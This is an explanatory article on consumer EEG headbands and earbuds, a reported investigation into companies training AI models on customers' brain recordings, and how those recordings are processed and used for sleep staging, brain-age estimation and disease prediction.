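# AI models trained on brainwave data from consumer EEG wearables

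## Consumer EEG devices and what the November 2026 investigation reported

Consumer EEG wearables are headbands, earbuds and headsets that record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. EEG stands for electroencephalography, a technique that dates from the 1920s and that hospitals use to diagnose epilepsy, among other things. People buy the consumer versions to track sleep, meditate or concentrate better, and the companies that sell them often keep the recordings. Over the years, companies have collected a large amount of brain data this way, and some have begun to train artificial intelligence on it. The practice drew wide attention in November 2026, when the magazine Science published an investigation into it.

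What a company can build from such a store depends first of all on the signal, which is a difficult one to work with.

### What EEG measures

When a neuron receives signals from its neighbours, small electric currents flow in and around it. The current from a single neuron is far too weak to detect from outside the head, so an electrode on the scalp registers a signal only when many thousands of neurons side by side are active at about the same moment and their currents add up. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* describes this signal as ripples of electrical activity from huge populations of neurons, averaged together. The device measures the voltage between the electrode and a reference point elsewhere on the head, typically a few hundred times a second, and the resulting voltage trace is called a channel.

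Even added up, the signal is faint, usually between 10 and 100 microvolts (millionths of a volt), while a heartbeat produces about a thousand microvolts at the chest. It is also blurred, because fluid, bone and skin lie between the electrode and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the skull conducts electricity badly. The current spreads sideways on its way out, so activity in one small patch of cortex shows up across several centimetres of scalp, and every electrode picks up a mixture from many patches. Muscles and eyes also produce voltages, often larger than the brain's. Headbands usually have electrodes on the forehead, where a blink can drown out the brain's signal.

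EEG shows when brain activity happens much more precisely than where it happens. Marcello Ienca, a neuroethicist at the Technical University of Munich, told Scientific American that it can pick up small voltage changes within hundreds of milliseconds of a person perceiving something. Because EEG is imprecise about location, consumer products mostly track overall states, such as alertness, tiredness or anxiety, rather than particular thoughts.

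Much of the information about those states lies in rhythms. The voltage at an electrode rises and falls at several speeds at once, and software can separate the slow oscillations from the fast ones and measure how strong each is. Researchers group the oscillations into bands by frequency, measured in hertz (cycles per second). The exact limits of the bands vary slightly between laboratories.

| Band | Frequency | A state in which it is prominent |
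|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.5–4 Hz | Deep sleep |
| Theta | 4–8 Hz | Drowsiness |
| Alpha | 8–13 Hz | Relaxed wakefulness with the eyes closed |
| Beta | 13–30 Hz | Alert, active thinking |

Alpha is the easiest band to see because, in most people, it strengthens at the back of the head soon after they close their eyes and weakens when they open them. But no band measures just one state. Theta also rises during some demanding mental tasks, and beta overlaps with the frequencies that tense muscles produce, so more beta on a forehead channel may come from concentration or a clenched jaw.

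### The devices and their makers

A hospital EEG usually has 19 or more electrodes, which a technician attaches with conductive gel. This is impractical for nightly use at home. According to the *Neurotech consumer market atlas*, an industry survey by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, dry electrodes solved this problem because they need no gel. Researchers first described them in 1994, and consumer brands adopted them in 2007. Those brands also used fewer channels, which made the devices smaller but the signal poorer.

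The atlas covers 271 companies devoted entirely to neurotechnology, 153 of which sell outside medicine. Nearly 64% of the consumer firms rely on EEG, compared with 26% of the medical ones. The atlas leaves out some potentially important entrants because it excludes larger companies for which neurotechnology is a sideline. Scientific American noted that Apple, for instance, patented a design in 2023 for EEG sensors that could go into its AirPods.

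The first consumer EEG devices were headbands and headsets. The best-known headband is Muse, which customers of the Canadian company Interaxon wear to meditate or sleep. *I tested the Muse Sleep Headband* (Jones, 2026) describes a week with the current model, the $474 Muse S Athena. Researchers and hobbyists also buy headsets from Emotiv, which have more electrodes than a headband. Neurable, a Boston company, builds electrodes into headphones.

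Earbuds are the newest of the main types. NextSense launched its Smartbuds in February 2026. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an advisory from the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls them the first wireless earbuds with built-in EEG sensors. The Smartbuds play sounds meant to deepen the wearer's sleep.

Sleep headbands and sleep earbuds can give their makers hours of recording a night from someone lying mostly still. Headsets and headphones tend to produce shorter recordings, with more muscle noise, from people who are awake and moving. Ramses Alcaide, Neurable's chief executive, credits AI with turning noisy signals from imperfect hardware into reliable data. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but the Centre for Future Generations also names extracting information from noisy signals as a main use of AI in the industry.

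In late 2025, Scientific American found it difficult to gather accurate user numbers for consumer EEG devices and gave only a rough figure of "many thousands of enthusiasts".

### How recordings train a model

The AI models discussed here are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. Training gradually changes those values to bring the models' output closer to the correct answer.

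In the traditional method, models learn from labels, which are correct answers that people attach to stretches of data. To label a night of sleep, an expert looks at the recording 30 seconds at a time and writes down which stage of sleep the person was in. The training software then compares the model's output with the expert's label for each stretch and adjusts the model to reduce the error. An eight-hour night contains 960 of these stretches, so labelling is slow and expensive. The recordings that customers make at home have no expert labels.

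Pretraining is a first phase of training that avoids the shortage of labelled data by having the model learn from the recordings themselves. In one common version, the software hides part of a recording and the model has to fill in the gap. The hidden part serves as the correct answer, so nobody needs to label anything. To fill gaps well in recordings from thousands of people, a model has to learn regularities such as the shape of a slow wave or the way two neighbouring channels vary together. Developers can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled data for one task. They hope to need far fewer labels at this stage because the model has already learned much of the signal's structure.

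A foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach in neuroscience, with EEG, brain scans and other neural recordings as the training data. The press generally uses the paper's term, "brain foundation model", while an EEG foundation model is one pretrained specifically on EEG. A Taiwanese news article, *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI* (許, 2026), explains that developers train these models on records of electrical signals instead of the text used for language models.

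These models need large amounts of varied data. Brains, skulls, devices and recording conditions differ, so a model trained on a narrow sample may fail on a new person. *A Simple Review of EEG Foundation Models* (2025) calls the diversity and representativeness of the dataset crucial, and notes that research teams with the resources can add their own recordings to the public collections. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California who builds foundation models of brain activity, told Scientific American that training data limit what a brain–computer interface can decode, and that these data are hard to obtain.

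Wearable makers have an unusual advantage in obtaining brain data. According to Hanley and colleagues, researchers and clinicians have historically collected it in tightly governed settings. A headband company receives recordings from paying customers as a by-product of its service. Under the traditional method, most of these recordings would have been of little use until someone labelled them, but pretraining can, at least in principle, use them without labels.

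### The investigation by Science

Science carried out its investigation with the AI Accountability Network of the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds journalism. The network funds and trains reporters who examine how companies and governments build and use AI, including the data that go into the models, according to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network* page. *The Global Harvesting of Brain Data*, the centre's page for this project, presents brain recordings as the next step after the location histories, heart rates and DNA that technology companies already collect.

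Science's investigation took a year, according to *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026), an article for the security company Malwarebytes. The reporters reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data, and their review included what each company's policies allow it to do with the recordings.

Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, published on 9 November, relays the main findings that consumer neurotechnology companies have together collected tens of millions of hours of EEG, and that several are using recordings to develop brain foundation models, which their privacy policies did not at first state explicitly. They include Interaxon, which trained a model on about 50,000 hours, and Emotiv, which has what it calls a "Large Brain model". Both have since changed their policies.

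A recording hour is one hour of one person's EEG, however many channels the device has. "Tens of millions" of hours reasonably means at least 20 million, or 2.5 million eight-hour nights. That much data could come from only about 7,000 customers wearing a headband every night for a year.

The total measures how much data the companies hold, not how much any of them has trained on, and the press coverage makes the two easy to confuse. Tom's Hardware mentioned AI training and the tens of millions of hours in the same headline, and the headline on 许's article described wearables as collecting tens of millions of hours in order to train AI. Interaxon's 50,000 hours are 0.25 per cent of 20 million, the low end of "tens of millions". The rest may be unused, may have gone into unannounced models, or may be too noisy to be worth training on. The total also does not show how many people were recorded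 or how much of the data is labelled, both of which matter a good deal to anyone building a model.

The two accounts of the investigation also differ on how common the practice is. Tom's Hardware refers to "several" companies, while 許 writes that the recordings are widely used for foundation models and that most companies do not disclose this. "Several" is the safer reading, since the two articles name only Interaxon and Emotiv as having trained on their customers' recordings. The evidence is firm for Interaxon, which acknowledged the training.

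The coverage gives little technical detail about the models, mostly a name or a number of hours rather than the model's design or its scores on standard tests. Bradbury offers seizure patterns as an example of what a model trained on many people's brainwaves might learn to recognise. But Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) notes that the investigation did not establish that Interaxon's model can detect seizures, and that Muse recordings come from fewer electrodes than clinical ones. The seizure detector that 許 describes comes from the startup Piramidal and the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group. It drew on more than 4 million hours of EEG and found 90% of seizures in early research. This result shows that large EEG collections can support a useful medical tool, but it is weak evidence about what a few dry electrodes on the forehead can support.

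Developers could train three kinds of model on recordings like those in the companies' archives. A sleep-staging model labels each 30 seconds of a night as wakefulness, REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams) or one of three depths of non-REM sleep (N1, N2 or N3). A mental-state classifier turns EEG into a score or a category such as focus, stress or calm. Scientific American reported that companies already offer headsets and software that give customers such scores in real time. Developers train an EEG foundation model on varied, mostly unlabelled recordings and can then adapt it to sleep staging, mental-state scoring or medical tasks such as finding seizures.

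## How a night on a headband becomes training data

To train any model, a company first has to turn its customers' recordings into clean stretches of numbers of equal length. The Muse headband is a good example because staff at its maker, Interaxon, have co-written papers that describe the processing. *Do try this at home* (Banville, Abou Jaoude and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account. It used recordings from more than 5,200 Muse customers to estimate people's age from their EEG. Interaxon may prepare the data differently for its commercial models.

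### From the skin to the server

The wearer puts the headband on at bedtime and starts a session in the Muse app. The headband records four channels, each the voltage between a reference electrode in the middle of the forehead and one of four other electrodes, two on the forehead and two behind the ears. Tec de Monterrey's *Muse 2 Headband Specifications* lists the channels as TP9, AF7, AF8 and TP10, names that come from the standard map of electrode positions. The AF electrodes are on the forehead, the TP electrodes are behind the ears, and odd numbers are on the left.

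An amplifier in the headband enlarges the tiny voltages, and a converter turns them into numbers. The converter samples each channel 256 times a second, enough to capture rhythms up to 128 Hz, far above the beta band. It rounds each sample to the nearest step on a fixed scale. According to the Docs.rs documentation for *muse-rs*, an independent program for reading Muse headbands, older models store each sample in 12 bits, with steps of about 0.49 microvolts. The current Athena model uses 14 bits, with steps of about 0.09 microvolts. Both steps are small compared with the brain's signal, so a badly fitting electrode usually distorts the recording more than the rounding does.

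A headband that records four channels at 256 samples a second produces about 3.7 million samples an hour, or 7.4 megabytes at two bytes per sample. The nights that Banville and colleagues studied averaged 7.6 hours, which makes about 28 million samples, or 56 megabytes, per night.

The headband sends the samples to the phone in small Bluetooth packets. In older headbands, each packet holds 12 samples from one channel, or about 47 milliseconds of signal. When the connection is weak, some packets never arrive and the recording has gaps. The phone then sends the recording to Interaxon's database.

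### Filtering, cutting and storing

Banville and colleagues first filled the gaps by drawing a straight line between the samples on either side. They then filtered out frequencies below 0.1 Hz, which are mostly slow drift, and above 49 Hz. They used narrower filters to reduce mains hum and interference from the headband's hardware at four frequencies. Two of those four, 16 and 21.3 Hz, are in the beta band, so the filters probably removed a little brain activity too.

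Next, the researchers cut each night into 30-second windows, the unit experts use to score sleep, and each meditation session into 10-second windows. They threw out any window where the voltage swung by more than 250 microvolts, because a swing that large usually comes from something other than the brain. Finally, they halved the sampling rate to 128 Hz. At that rate, a 30-second window contains 3,840 samples per channel. An average night yields about 914 windows before rejections.

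The recordings also come with metadata, including the customer's sex and age, whether they were meditating or sleeping, and at what time. Customers entered their own ages, which the researchers could not check. Motion sensors in the headband add about 52 readings a second, and optical sensors that track the pulse add 64.

The Muse product page describes a feature that plays quiet sounds in time with the wearer's slow waves during deep sleep. A developer would want a log of those sounds, because without one a model might treat the brain's response to them as ordinary sleep. Bradbury reports that Interaxon removed names and email addresses before using recordings for training.

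### Artifacts

Artifacts are parts of the signal that do not come from the brain, such as voltages from muscles and eyes. The front of the eye is electrically positive compared with the back, so blinks and eye movements produce large, slow waves on the forehead channels. Software can mistake these waves for delta or theta activity. Some artifacts are useful, since rapid eye movements help to identify REM sleep.

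Other artifacts come from the electrodes. Banville, Wood and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust learning from corrupted EEG with dynamic spatial filtering* that movement shifts an electrode against the skin and causes sharp jumps in the voltage. If the electrode does not settle back properly, its channel may carry little except noise from the circuit and nearby electrical equipment. A hospital technician can notice and fix this, but a sleeping customer may lose the channel for the rest of the night.

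Good electrode contact can be hard to get even with help. Zhou and Dou (2022), in *EEG4Students*, mailed Muse headsets to three volunteers during the COVID-19 pandemic and coached them over video calls. Two of the three could not get a stable signal from all four electrodes at once. The researchers had also recorded 16 people in person before the pandemic, and only 11 of them had enough usable data after cleaning. The side electrodes gave the most trouble because the headset did not fit every head, so the researchers tightened it with rubber bands. This was a small study of awake students with older headsets, so its failure rate may not apply to the current fabric headband.

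The simplest way to deal with artifacts is to discard the affected windows, but if one electrode is loose, this can also discard good data from the other three. Researchers with many electrodes can instead estimate a bad channel from its neighbours, or use software to separate eye and muscle signals from the brain's. Both methods work poorly with four electrodes spread around the head. Motion and pulse sensors can help to identify artifacts, according to *Smart Wearable EEG Devices*, a 2026 review.

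In their 2021 paper, Banville and colleagues introduced dynamic spatial filtering, a method for devices with few channels. They placed a small neural network in front of the model that does the task, such as sleep staging. For each window X, this network measures how strongly each channel varies and how each pair of channels varies together. From these measurements it calculates weights W and offsets b, then passes on W(X)X + b(X) in place of the original window. Each new channel is a weighted sum of the old ones plus an offset, and a noisy channel can receive a weight of zero. During training, the researchers mixed random noise into each channel with a probability of 50% so that the network would learn to do without bad channels.

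The test used 98 overnight Muse recordings from 67 customers, which a trained scorer had labelled with sleep stages. The models were trained on the cleaner recordings and tested on the 17 noisiest. Balanced accuracy is the share of windows a model labels correctly in each of the five stages, averaged across the stages. Its median was 58.4% for an ordinary network and 65.0% with the new method, and all 17 recordings improved. The gain is real, but the test was small and the new method still makes many errors on noisy recordings.

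The experiment also showed that results with simulated noise are a poor guide to results on recordings made at home. Training on corrupted data had helped an ordinary network when the researchers added artificial noise to clinical recordings. On the noisy Muse recordings, it made the same kind of network worse on average unless they combined it with the new filtering. One likely reason is that real interference often affects several channels together, while the artificial noise affected each channel independently.

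### How much Interaxon has stored

Interaxon, which does business as Muse, the name of its headband, announced in June 2025 that it had collected over 1 billion minutes (16.7 million hours) of EEG from more than 16 million sessions. At 7.4 megabytes an hour, the raw EEG would be roughly 120 terabytes and fit on seven large hard drives. The data Interaxon used for training, about 50,000 hours, would fit on a laptop.

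The figures also imply an average session of about 62 minutes, longer than most meditation sessions but much shorter than a night's sleep. In Banville and colleagues' 2024 datasets, meditation sessions averaged 14 minutes and nights averaged 457. If those averages held for the whole collection, about one session in nine would be a night's sleep, but sleep would account for about 80% of the hours. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose only recordings above a minimum length and with excellent signal quality, but it suggests that most of the collection was recorded during sleep.

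It has also grown quickly. Interaxon's January 2021 press release, *New Deep Learning Discovery Paves Way for AI Interpretation of Brainwave Data*, gave a total of 165 million minutes, about a sixth of the 2025 figure. Longer recordings probably explain part of the growth, since the company launched its first sleep headband in 2019. However, the 2021 figure refers to meditation and may leave out sleep.

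If the investigation's total of tens of millions of hours includes Interaxon's recordings, they could make up a large share of it, and more than 80% if the total is near 20 million. But the billion minutes is the company's own count, and a night with a loose electrode adds as much to it as a clean one, so the count doesn't show how many minutes have four working channels.

### Compared with a clinical recording

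Banville and colleagues tested their 2021 method on the overnight Muse recordings and on recordings from a hospital and from sleep clinics. The three datasets show how the settings differ.

| | Hospital EEG | Sleep clinic | Muse at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,329 patients | 994 people with known or suspected sleep apnoea | 67 customers |
| EEG channels | 27 to 36 | 6 | 4 |
| Electrode positions | All over the scalp | Front, middle and back of the head | Forehead and behind the ears |
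| Supervision | Trained staff | Trained staff | None |
| Expert labels | Normal or abnormal, for each recording | A sleep stage for every 30 seconds | A sleep stage for every 30 seconds |

The headband has no electrode over the top or back of the head, where alpha is strongest in most people. Guiomar Niso, a neuroscientist at the Cajal Institute in Madrid, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers who use it have to plan their studies around a few frontal sensors. Chris Aimone, a co-founder of Interaxon, said the current model records an "interesting macroscopic signal" and does not pinpoint activity.

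Models that use few channels are also more vulnerable when one is corrupted. When Banville and colleagues corrupted one or two channels of the hospital recordings, models with 21 channels lost little accuracy, while models with two or six lost as much as 30%. But extra channels did not help when noise was likely to affect any of them, and when that noise was heavy, the two-channel models were more robust than the 21-channel ones.

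Few Muse recordings have labels like those in the Muse column. The 98 scored recordings total about 620 hours, a tiny fraction of the 16.7 million hours the company later reported. For the 2024 study, researchers assigned sleep stages using a model trained on a labelled subset of Muse nights. The model can label any number of nights with little effort, but any mistakes it makes become part of the new data.

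### Who is in the data and who is missing

Customers' recordings have some advantages over clinical ones. People usually have a hospital EEG because a doctor suspects a problem, so hospital archives contain relatively few healthy brains. Most people who buy a headband to meditate or sleep better are presumably in reasonable health, and they record themselves in their own beds. Consumer datasets can also include far more people than a typical laboratory study. *Characterizing Population EEG Dynamics throughout Adulthood* used data from more than 6,000 people who recorded themselves in everyday surroundings, enough to trace how EEG changes with each year of age and how those changes differ between men and women.

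The 2024 age study is good evidence that these recordings contain useful information despite the noise. Banville and colleagues estimated customers' ages from sleep data with an average error of 7.6 years, compared with 11.4 years for guessing the median age every time. An earlier study of clinical sleep recordings had an error of 7.8 years, but the two groups of people differed, so the comparison is loose.

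Consumer devices can also record the same person hundreds of times, whereas the hospital dataset in the table averages 1.3 recordings per patient. Banville and colleagues followed eight frequent Muse users through 1,036 sessions, over periods of 153 to 529 days. A person's estimated age typically varied by three to six years from session to session, but the average hardly moved over the months. Hundreds of recordings make it much easier to separate a lasting trait from the effects of a bad night, which a researcher cannot do with a single recording.

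But these customers are not a representative sample of the population. The headband is expensive, and it appeals to people who already care about sleep or meditation. The 2024 datasets include only people aged 18 to 81, and women contributed 39% of the meditation sessions in the main set. People with serious neurological illness are probably rare in the collection, and the researchers had no medical information to identify them. A company that wanted to train a seizure detector would therefore need clinical data as well.

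Frequent users also contribute much more data than occasional ones. Muse's *Our story* reports over 500,000 members, which gives an average of about 33 hours each. Someone who wore the headband every night for a year would contribute nearly 2,800 hours, more than 80 times the average. A developer can correct for this by limiting the hours per person. Bias from data cleaning is harder to correct, because a strict quality filter tends to remove people whom the headband fits badly and people who move a lot in their sleep.

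## Sleep staging models

Sleep staging is the best-established use of EEG from wearables. Apps add up the 30-second windows in each stage to show customers how much deep sleep they had, and some devices use the stages during the night to time the sounds they play.

### The five stages

Sleep technicians use a manual from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine to recognise wakefulness and each stage of sleep. The signs and shares in this table come from *Evaluating the performance of wearable EEG sleep monitoring devices* (Markov, Elgendi and Menon, 2025), a meta-analysis of 43 studies.

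| Stage | Main signs | Average share of windows |
|---|---|---|
| Wake | Alpha rhythm | 18% |
| N1 | Theta waves | 7% |
| N2 | Sleep spindles and K-complexes | 41% |
| N3 (deep sleep) | Slow waves in the delta band | 17% |
| REM | Mixed frequencies, sawtooth-shaped waves, rapid eye movements | 17% |

A sleep spindle is a burst of waves at roughly 11 to 16 Hz that swells and fades within a second or two. A K-complex is a single large wave that stands out from the background. Slow waves are also large and recur about once a second, because huge numbers of neurons in the cortex fall silent and become active again together. Slow waves are usually strongest towards the front of the head, so a headband is well placed to record them.

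N1 and REM are harder to recognise from EEG alone. N1 is a brief transitional stage with low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity and no feature as distinctive as a sleep spindle. REM can look much like N1 or drowsy wakefulness, so technicians also check for eye movements and slack chin muscles.

### How developers train a staging model

Developers usually get labels by having people wear the device during polysomnography, the laboratory sleep test that also records the eyes, muscles and breathing. An expert scores the laboratory recording, and the developers copy each label to the same 30 seconds of the wearable's recording. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Self-Supervised Learning for Label-Efficient Sleep Staging* (Estevan, Sierra-Torralba and colleagues, 2025), experts need the extra signals to score reliably, and scoring one eight-hour night can take them two hours. The researchers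 work for Bitbrain, a Spanish company that makes a sleep headband. Three experts scored each of the 128 nights in the researchers' labelled dataset, and a fourth settled any 30-second window that all three had labelled differently.

Interaxon trained its sleep staging model without using a laboratory sleep test. Instead, two technologists scored 200 nights of Muse recordings from 147 people directly from the headband's signals, according to Muse's *Revolutionizing sleep monitoring*. The company used 126 nights to train the model, 33 to tune it and 41 to test it. On the test nights, the model agreed with the technologists on 86% of windows. That is a good result, but it measures how well the model imitates a person reading four Muse channels, and both would miss anything those channels don't record.

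Developers can also train a model on archived laboratory recordings and then apply it to a headband. *Sleep Staging for Wearable Electroencephalography*, a 2025 conference paper on a different headband, found that this worked better when the laboratory electrodes were close to the positions of the headband's electrodes and the researchers filtered the laboratory data to resemble the headband's signal.

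Bitbrain's network is a typical staging model. Its first part reduces each 30-second window of signal from two forehead channels, 7,680 samples in all, to 64 numbers that describe it. The second part takes these numbers for 100 consecutive windows, or 50 minutes, and scores each window for each of the five sleep stages. The model then assigns each window its highest-scoring stage.

Models use neighbouring windows because a single window is often ambiguous. Thirty seconds of low-amplitude, mixed-frequency activity is probably N1 if the person was awake a minute earlier, but REM if there are rapid eye movements just before and after. Technicians use the same context when they score a night's recording by eye.

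### Measuring agreement

Simple accuracy can be misleading because the stages are so unequal. Only about 7% of windows are N1, so a model that never detected N1 would still be right about whether a window was N1 93% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of windows on which two scorers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each assigns each stage. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are called "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect".

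Suppose an expert and a model each sort the same 100 windows into "deep" sleep and "other", and each marks 20 as deep. They agree on 15 deep windows and 75 other windows, so p_o is 0.90. By chance, both would choose "deep" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the windows and "other" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so p_e is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A model that marked every window "other" would agree with the expert 80% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

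Human scorers also disagree with each other. Markov and colleagues cite an average agreement of 82.6%. If both scorers assign the stages in the proportions shown in the table above, p_e is about 0.26 and kappa is about 0.76.

Two experts disagree on about one label in six, which sets a practical ceiling for models trained and graded on human labels. A model that matched one expert on 95% of windows would mostly have learned that expert's habits, and would do worse against anyone else. Combining several experts' labels raises the ceiling a little because some of their errors cancel out. Bitbrain's best model reached 87% accuracy against its consensus labels.

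### How well consumer devices perform

*Assessing the performance of a portable electroencephalographic sleep monitor* (Lanthier, Foti and colleagues, 2025) reports the best independent test of the Muse S headband. Fifty-six adults spent a night in an Ottawa sleep laboratory wearing the headband and the full set of laboratory sensors. Interaxon's software scored the headband data, and a technologist who could not see its results scored the laboratory recording. The researchers excluded nine people because the headband's signal was poor.

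For the other 47, the overall kappa was 0.76. It was highest for REM (0.85) and wake (0.84), followed by N3 (0.77) and N2 (0.75), and was only 0.41 for N1. The headband overestimated deep sleep by an average of 15 minutes (75 minutes, compared with 60 in the laboratory). This error varied between people with a standard deviation of 21 minutes, so a small change in a customer's deep sleep reading is weak evidence of a real change.

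Muse advertises the study's accuracies of 88% to 96%, but these are for one stage at a time, with N1 and N2 combined as light sleep. Each misclassified window counts as an error for two stages, its true stage and the one the model assigned. Together, the accuracies imply that the model classified about 87% of windows correctly among four categories. This figure would be lower if N1 and N2 were separate.

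A research award to one of the scientists paid for the study, and Interaxon supplied headbands but no money, according to the disclosure in the journal version (Lanthier, 2026). The team's hospital institute has since supported a project with Muse on detecting sleep apnoea at home, according to Carleton University's *MUSE (Interaxon) project story* (2026).

The next table compares this result with tests of in-ear devices and of the Dreem headband, which Beacon Biosignals now owns. All the figures except those for Muse come from Markov and colleagues, who do not list who funded each study. This omission matters because device makers often test their own products.

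| Device and year of study | People | Setting | Overall kappa | Kappa for N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse S, 2025 | 47 adults | Laboratory, one night | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Dreem, 2020 | 25 mostly healthy adults | Laboratory, one night | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Dreem, 2025 | 62 older adults, 12 with Alzheimer's disease | Laboratory, one night | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| In-ear prototype, 2025 | 14 people, most with sleep apnoea | Laboratory, one night | 0.77 | 0.56 |
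| In-ear prototype, 2023 | 20 healthy adults | Home, four nights, fitted by a specialist | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| In-ear prototype, 2023 | 10 healthy adults | Home, two nights, fitted by the wearer | 0.72 | 0.23 |

In every row, the model does worst on N1, as human scorers also do. The two Dreem studies suggest that results from younger adults may not apply to older adults, although the software may also have differed.

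The in-ear results are surprisingly good for electrodes so far from the top of the head, but they come from small studies of prototypes with at least two electrodes in each ear. The IDUN Guardian, a commercial kit with one electrode per ear, did worse in a 2024 study of ten people. Even an expert reading its signal by eye found only 47% of the REM windows.

Across the 32 studies in the meta-analysis that used all five stages, the average kappa was 0.68, and the average for N1 was 0.31. Most of the 43 studies took place in laboratories, and participants fitted the device themselves in only one. Customers fit their own devices every night, so the published figures probably overstate how well staging works at home. Lanthier and colleagues also noticed that the Muse signal sometimes deteriorated after 14 to 20 nights of use.

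### Interaxon's claim of expert-level staging

In June 2025, Muse announced staging accuracy "on par with expert sleep scorers", but did not give a kappa or the number of people tested. The Ottawa study, published six months later, broadly supports the claim. Its kappa of 0.76 is about the same as that of two human experts who agree 82.6% of the time.

But the conditions favoured the headband. Technicians put it on, the participants' average age was 32, and the result excludes the 16% of people with poor recordings. The study also tested version 2 of Interaxon's staging algorithm, while Muse credited a new foundation model in its announcement, so the study is not direct evidence about that model. Muse also described its system as "going beyond human capabilities", which cannot be shown by a test that treats a human's labels as the correct answers.

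### What unlabelled nights add

Pretraining lets a company use unlabelled sleep recordings from its customers as well as labelled laboratory recordings. Estevan and colleagues tested how much this improves staging, using 239 unlabelled overnight recordings from people over 60 who had put on Bitbrain's headband themselves at home.

The researchers compared several pretraining methods. In one of the best, called SimCLR, the software makes two altered copies of each 30-second window of the recording. It then trains the first part of the network to produce more similar descriptions for copies of the same window than for copies of different windows. This forces the network to pick up features that survive the alterations. They then trained the whole network on labelled overnight recordings from a laboratory.

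Pretraining helped more when there were fewer labelled nights. With about 10 labelled nights, the best pretraining method raised accuracy from 72.1% to 80.2%. With all 128, accuracy rose only from 86.4% to 87.2%. In 2021, Interaxon reported a similar advantage from pretraining when labels were few.

For sleep staging alone, training on unlabelled nights mainly saves the cost of labelling. An expert who takes two hours to label one night would need about 256 hours to label 128 nights, which a company can afford. A model trained on those labels can improve only slightly before its accuracy reaches the limit set by disagreement between human scorers.

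Pretraining on home recordings could make a model more reliable at home, because they contain noise from loose electrodes and restless sleepers that laboratory recordings mostly lack. The researchers could not measure this benefit because all their labelled test nights came from the laboratory. They found that the home nights were about as useful for pretraining as an equal share of the laboratory nights, even though the people recorded at home were older.

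### Timing sounds to slow waves

A model that scores a finished night can use data from before and after each moment, but one that runs during the night must work quickly, using only the data recorded so far. Muse uses real-time staging to wake customers from light sleep or in the middle of a dream, and to play sounds during deep sleep.

The sounds require the most precise timing. The software uses staging to detect deep sleep, but a slow wave lasts only about a second, so a faster program also has to follow the wave and predict its next peak. The headband then plays a quiet burst of pink noise, a soft hiss, in time with the wave. This is meant to strengthen the waves that follow without waking the wearer. Muse (2026) says its version, Deep Sleep Boost, pauses if it detects signs of disturbance.

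Some laboratory research supports using timed sounds to increase deep sleep. Muse cites a 2013 trial by Ngo and colleagues in which the sounds increased slow-wave activity by nearly 50% and improved overnight memory by about 20%. It also cites a pilot study of people with Alzheimer's disease in which time in deep sleep rose by about 60%. These results make the method plausible, but they come from other equipment, so they are weak evidence of how well it works with a consumer headband.

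The company reports that in beta testing of its own feature, sequences of slow waves were 24% longer and occurred 42% more often per minute of deep sleep. Its headline figure, 76% more slow waves within such sequences, comes from multiplying these two results (1.24 × 1.42 = 1.76). The announcement does not give the number of testers or describe any comparison with nights without sound.

It also gives no results for memory or alertness the next day. A sound can trigger a slow wave directly, so more slow waves do not necessarily mean more restful sleep. A convincing test would play the sounds only on randomly chosen nights, without telling the wearers which, and measure how they felt and performed each morning.

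### Age and disease risk

Sleep EEG also contains information that the five stages leave out. People have fewer slow waves and spindles as they get older (PsyPost, *Advanced meditation techniques linked to younger brain age during sleep*). A model can learn these changes and estimate a person's age from a night's recording. Researchers call the estimate "brain age" and study people whose brain age is higher than their real age.

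Sun, Paixao and colleagues (2018), in *Brain Age from the Electroencephalogram of Sleep*, trained a model to estimate brain age using polysomnography from thousands of people. In healthy participants, its estimates differed from real age by 8.1 years on average. People with neurological or psychiatric disease tended to have a brain age above their real age.

Interaxon's age study, described in the previous section, did the same with consumer recordings and had a similar error. It also shows how staging can help build other models, because Banville and colleagues calculated separate features for each stage. Individually, N2 and N3, the stages with spindles and slow waves, gave the lowest errors, about 8.5 years each, compared with 9.6 for wakefulness or REM. Using all the stages together worked best.

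Brain age has attracted interest because it may predict disease. Neuroscience News' *What Your Brain Waves Say About Your Future Memory* reports on a study of about 7,000 people in which the risk of dementia rose by nearly 40% for every ten years that brain age exceeded real age. This is an average across a large group. Muse reports a typical error of about seven years for its own estimates, so a customer whose brain age comes out ten years above their real age may just have had an unusual reading. Interaxon's study had no medical records, so it could not test whether brain age measured with a headband predicts illness.

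The largest effort to predict disease from sleep is SleepFM, a foundation model that Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) describe in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*. They pretrained it on polysomnography from about 65,000 people, including brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals, drawn from a collection of more than 585,000 hours. The model learned to match each type of signal with the others recorded at the same time. The researchers then linked recordings from Stanford's sleep clinic to the patients' later medical records and trained the model to predict which diseases each patient would develop.

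SleepFM's risk predictions had a C-index of at least 0.75 for 130 conditions, including 0.85 for dementia, 0.80 for heart failure and 0.78 for stroke. The C-index is the share of patient pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who fell ill first, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

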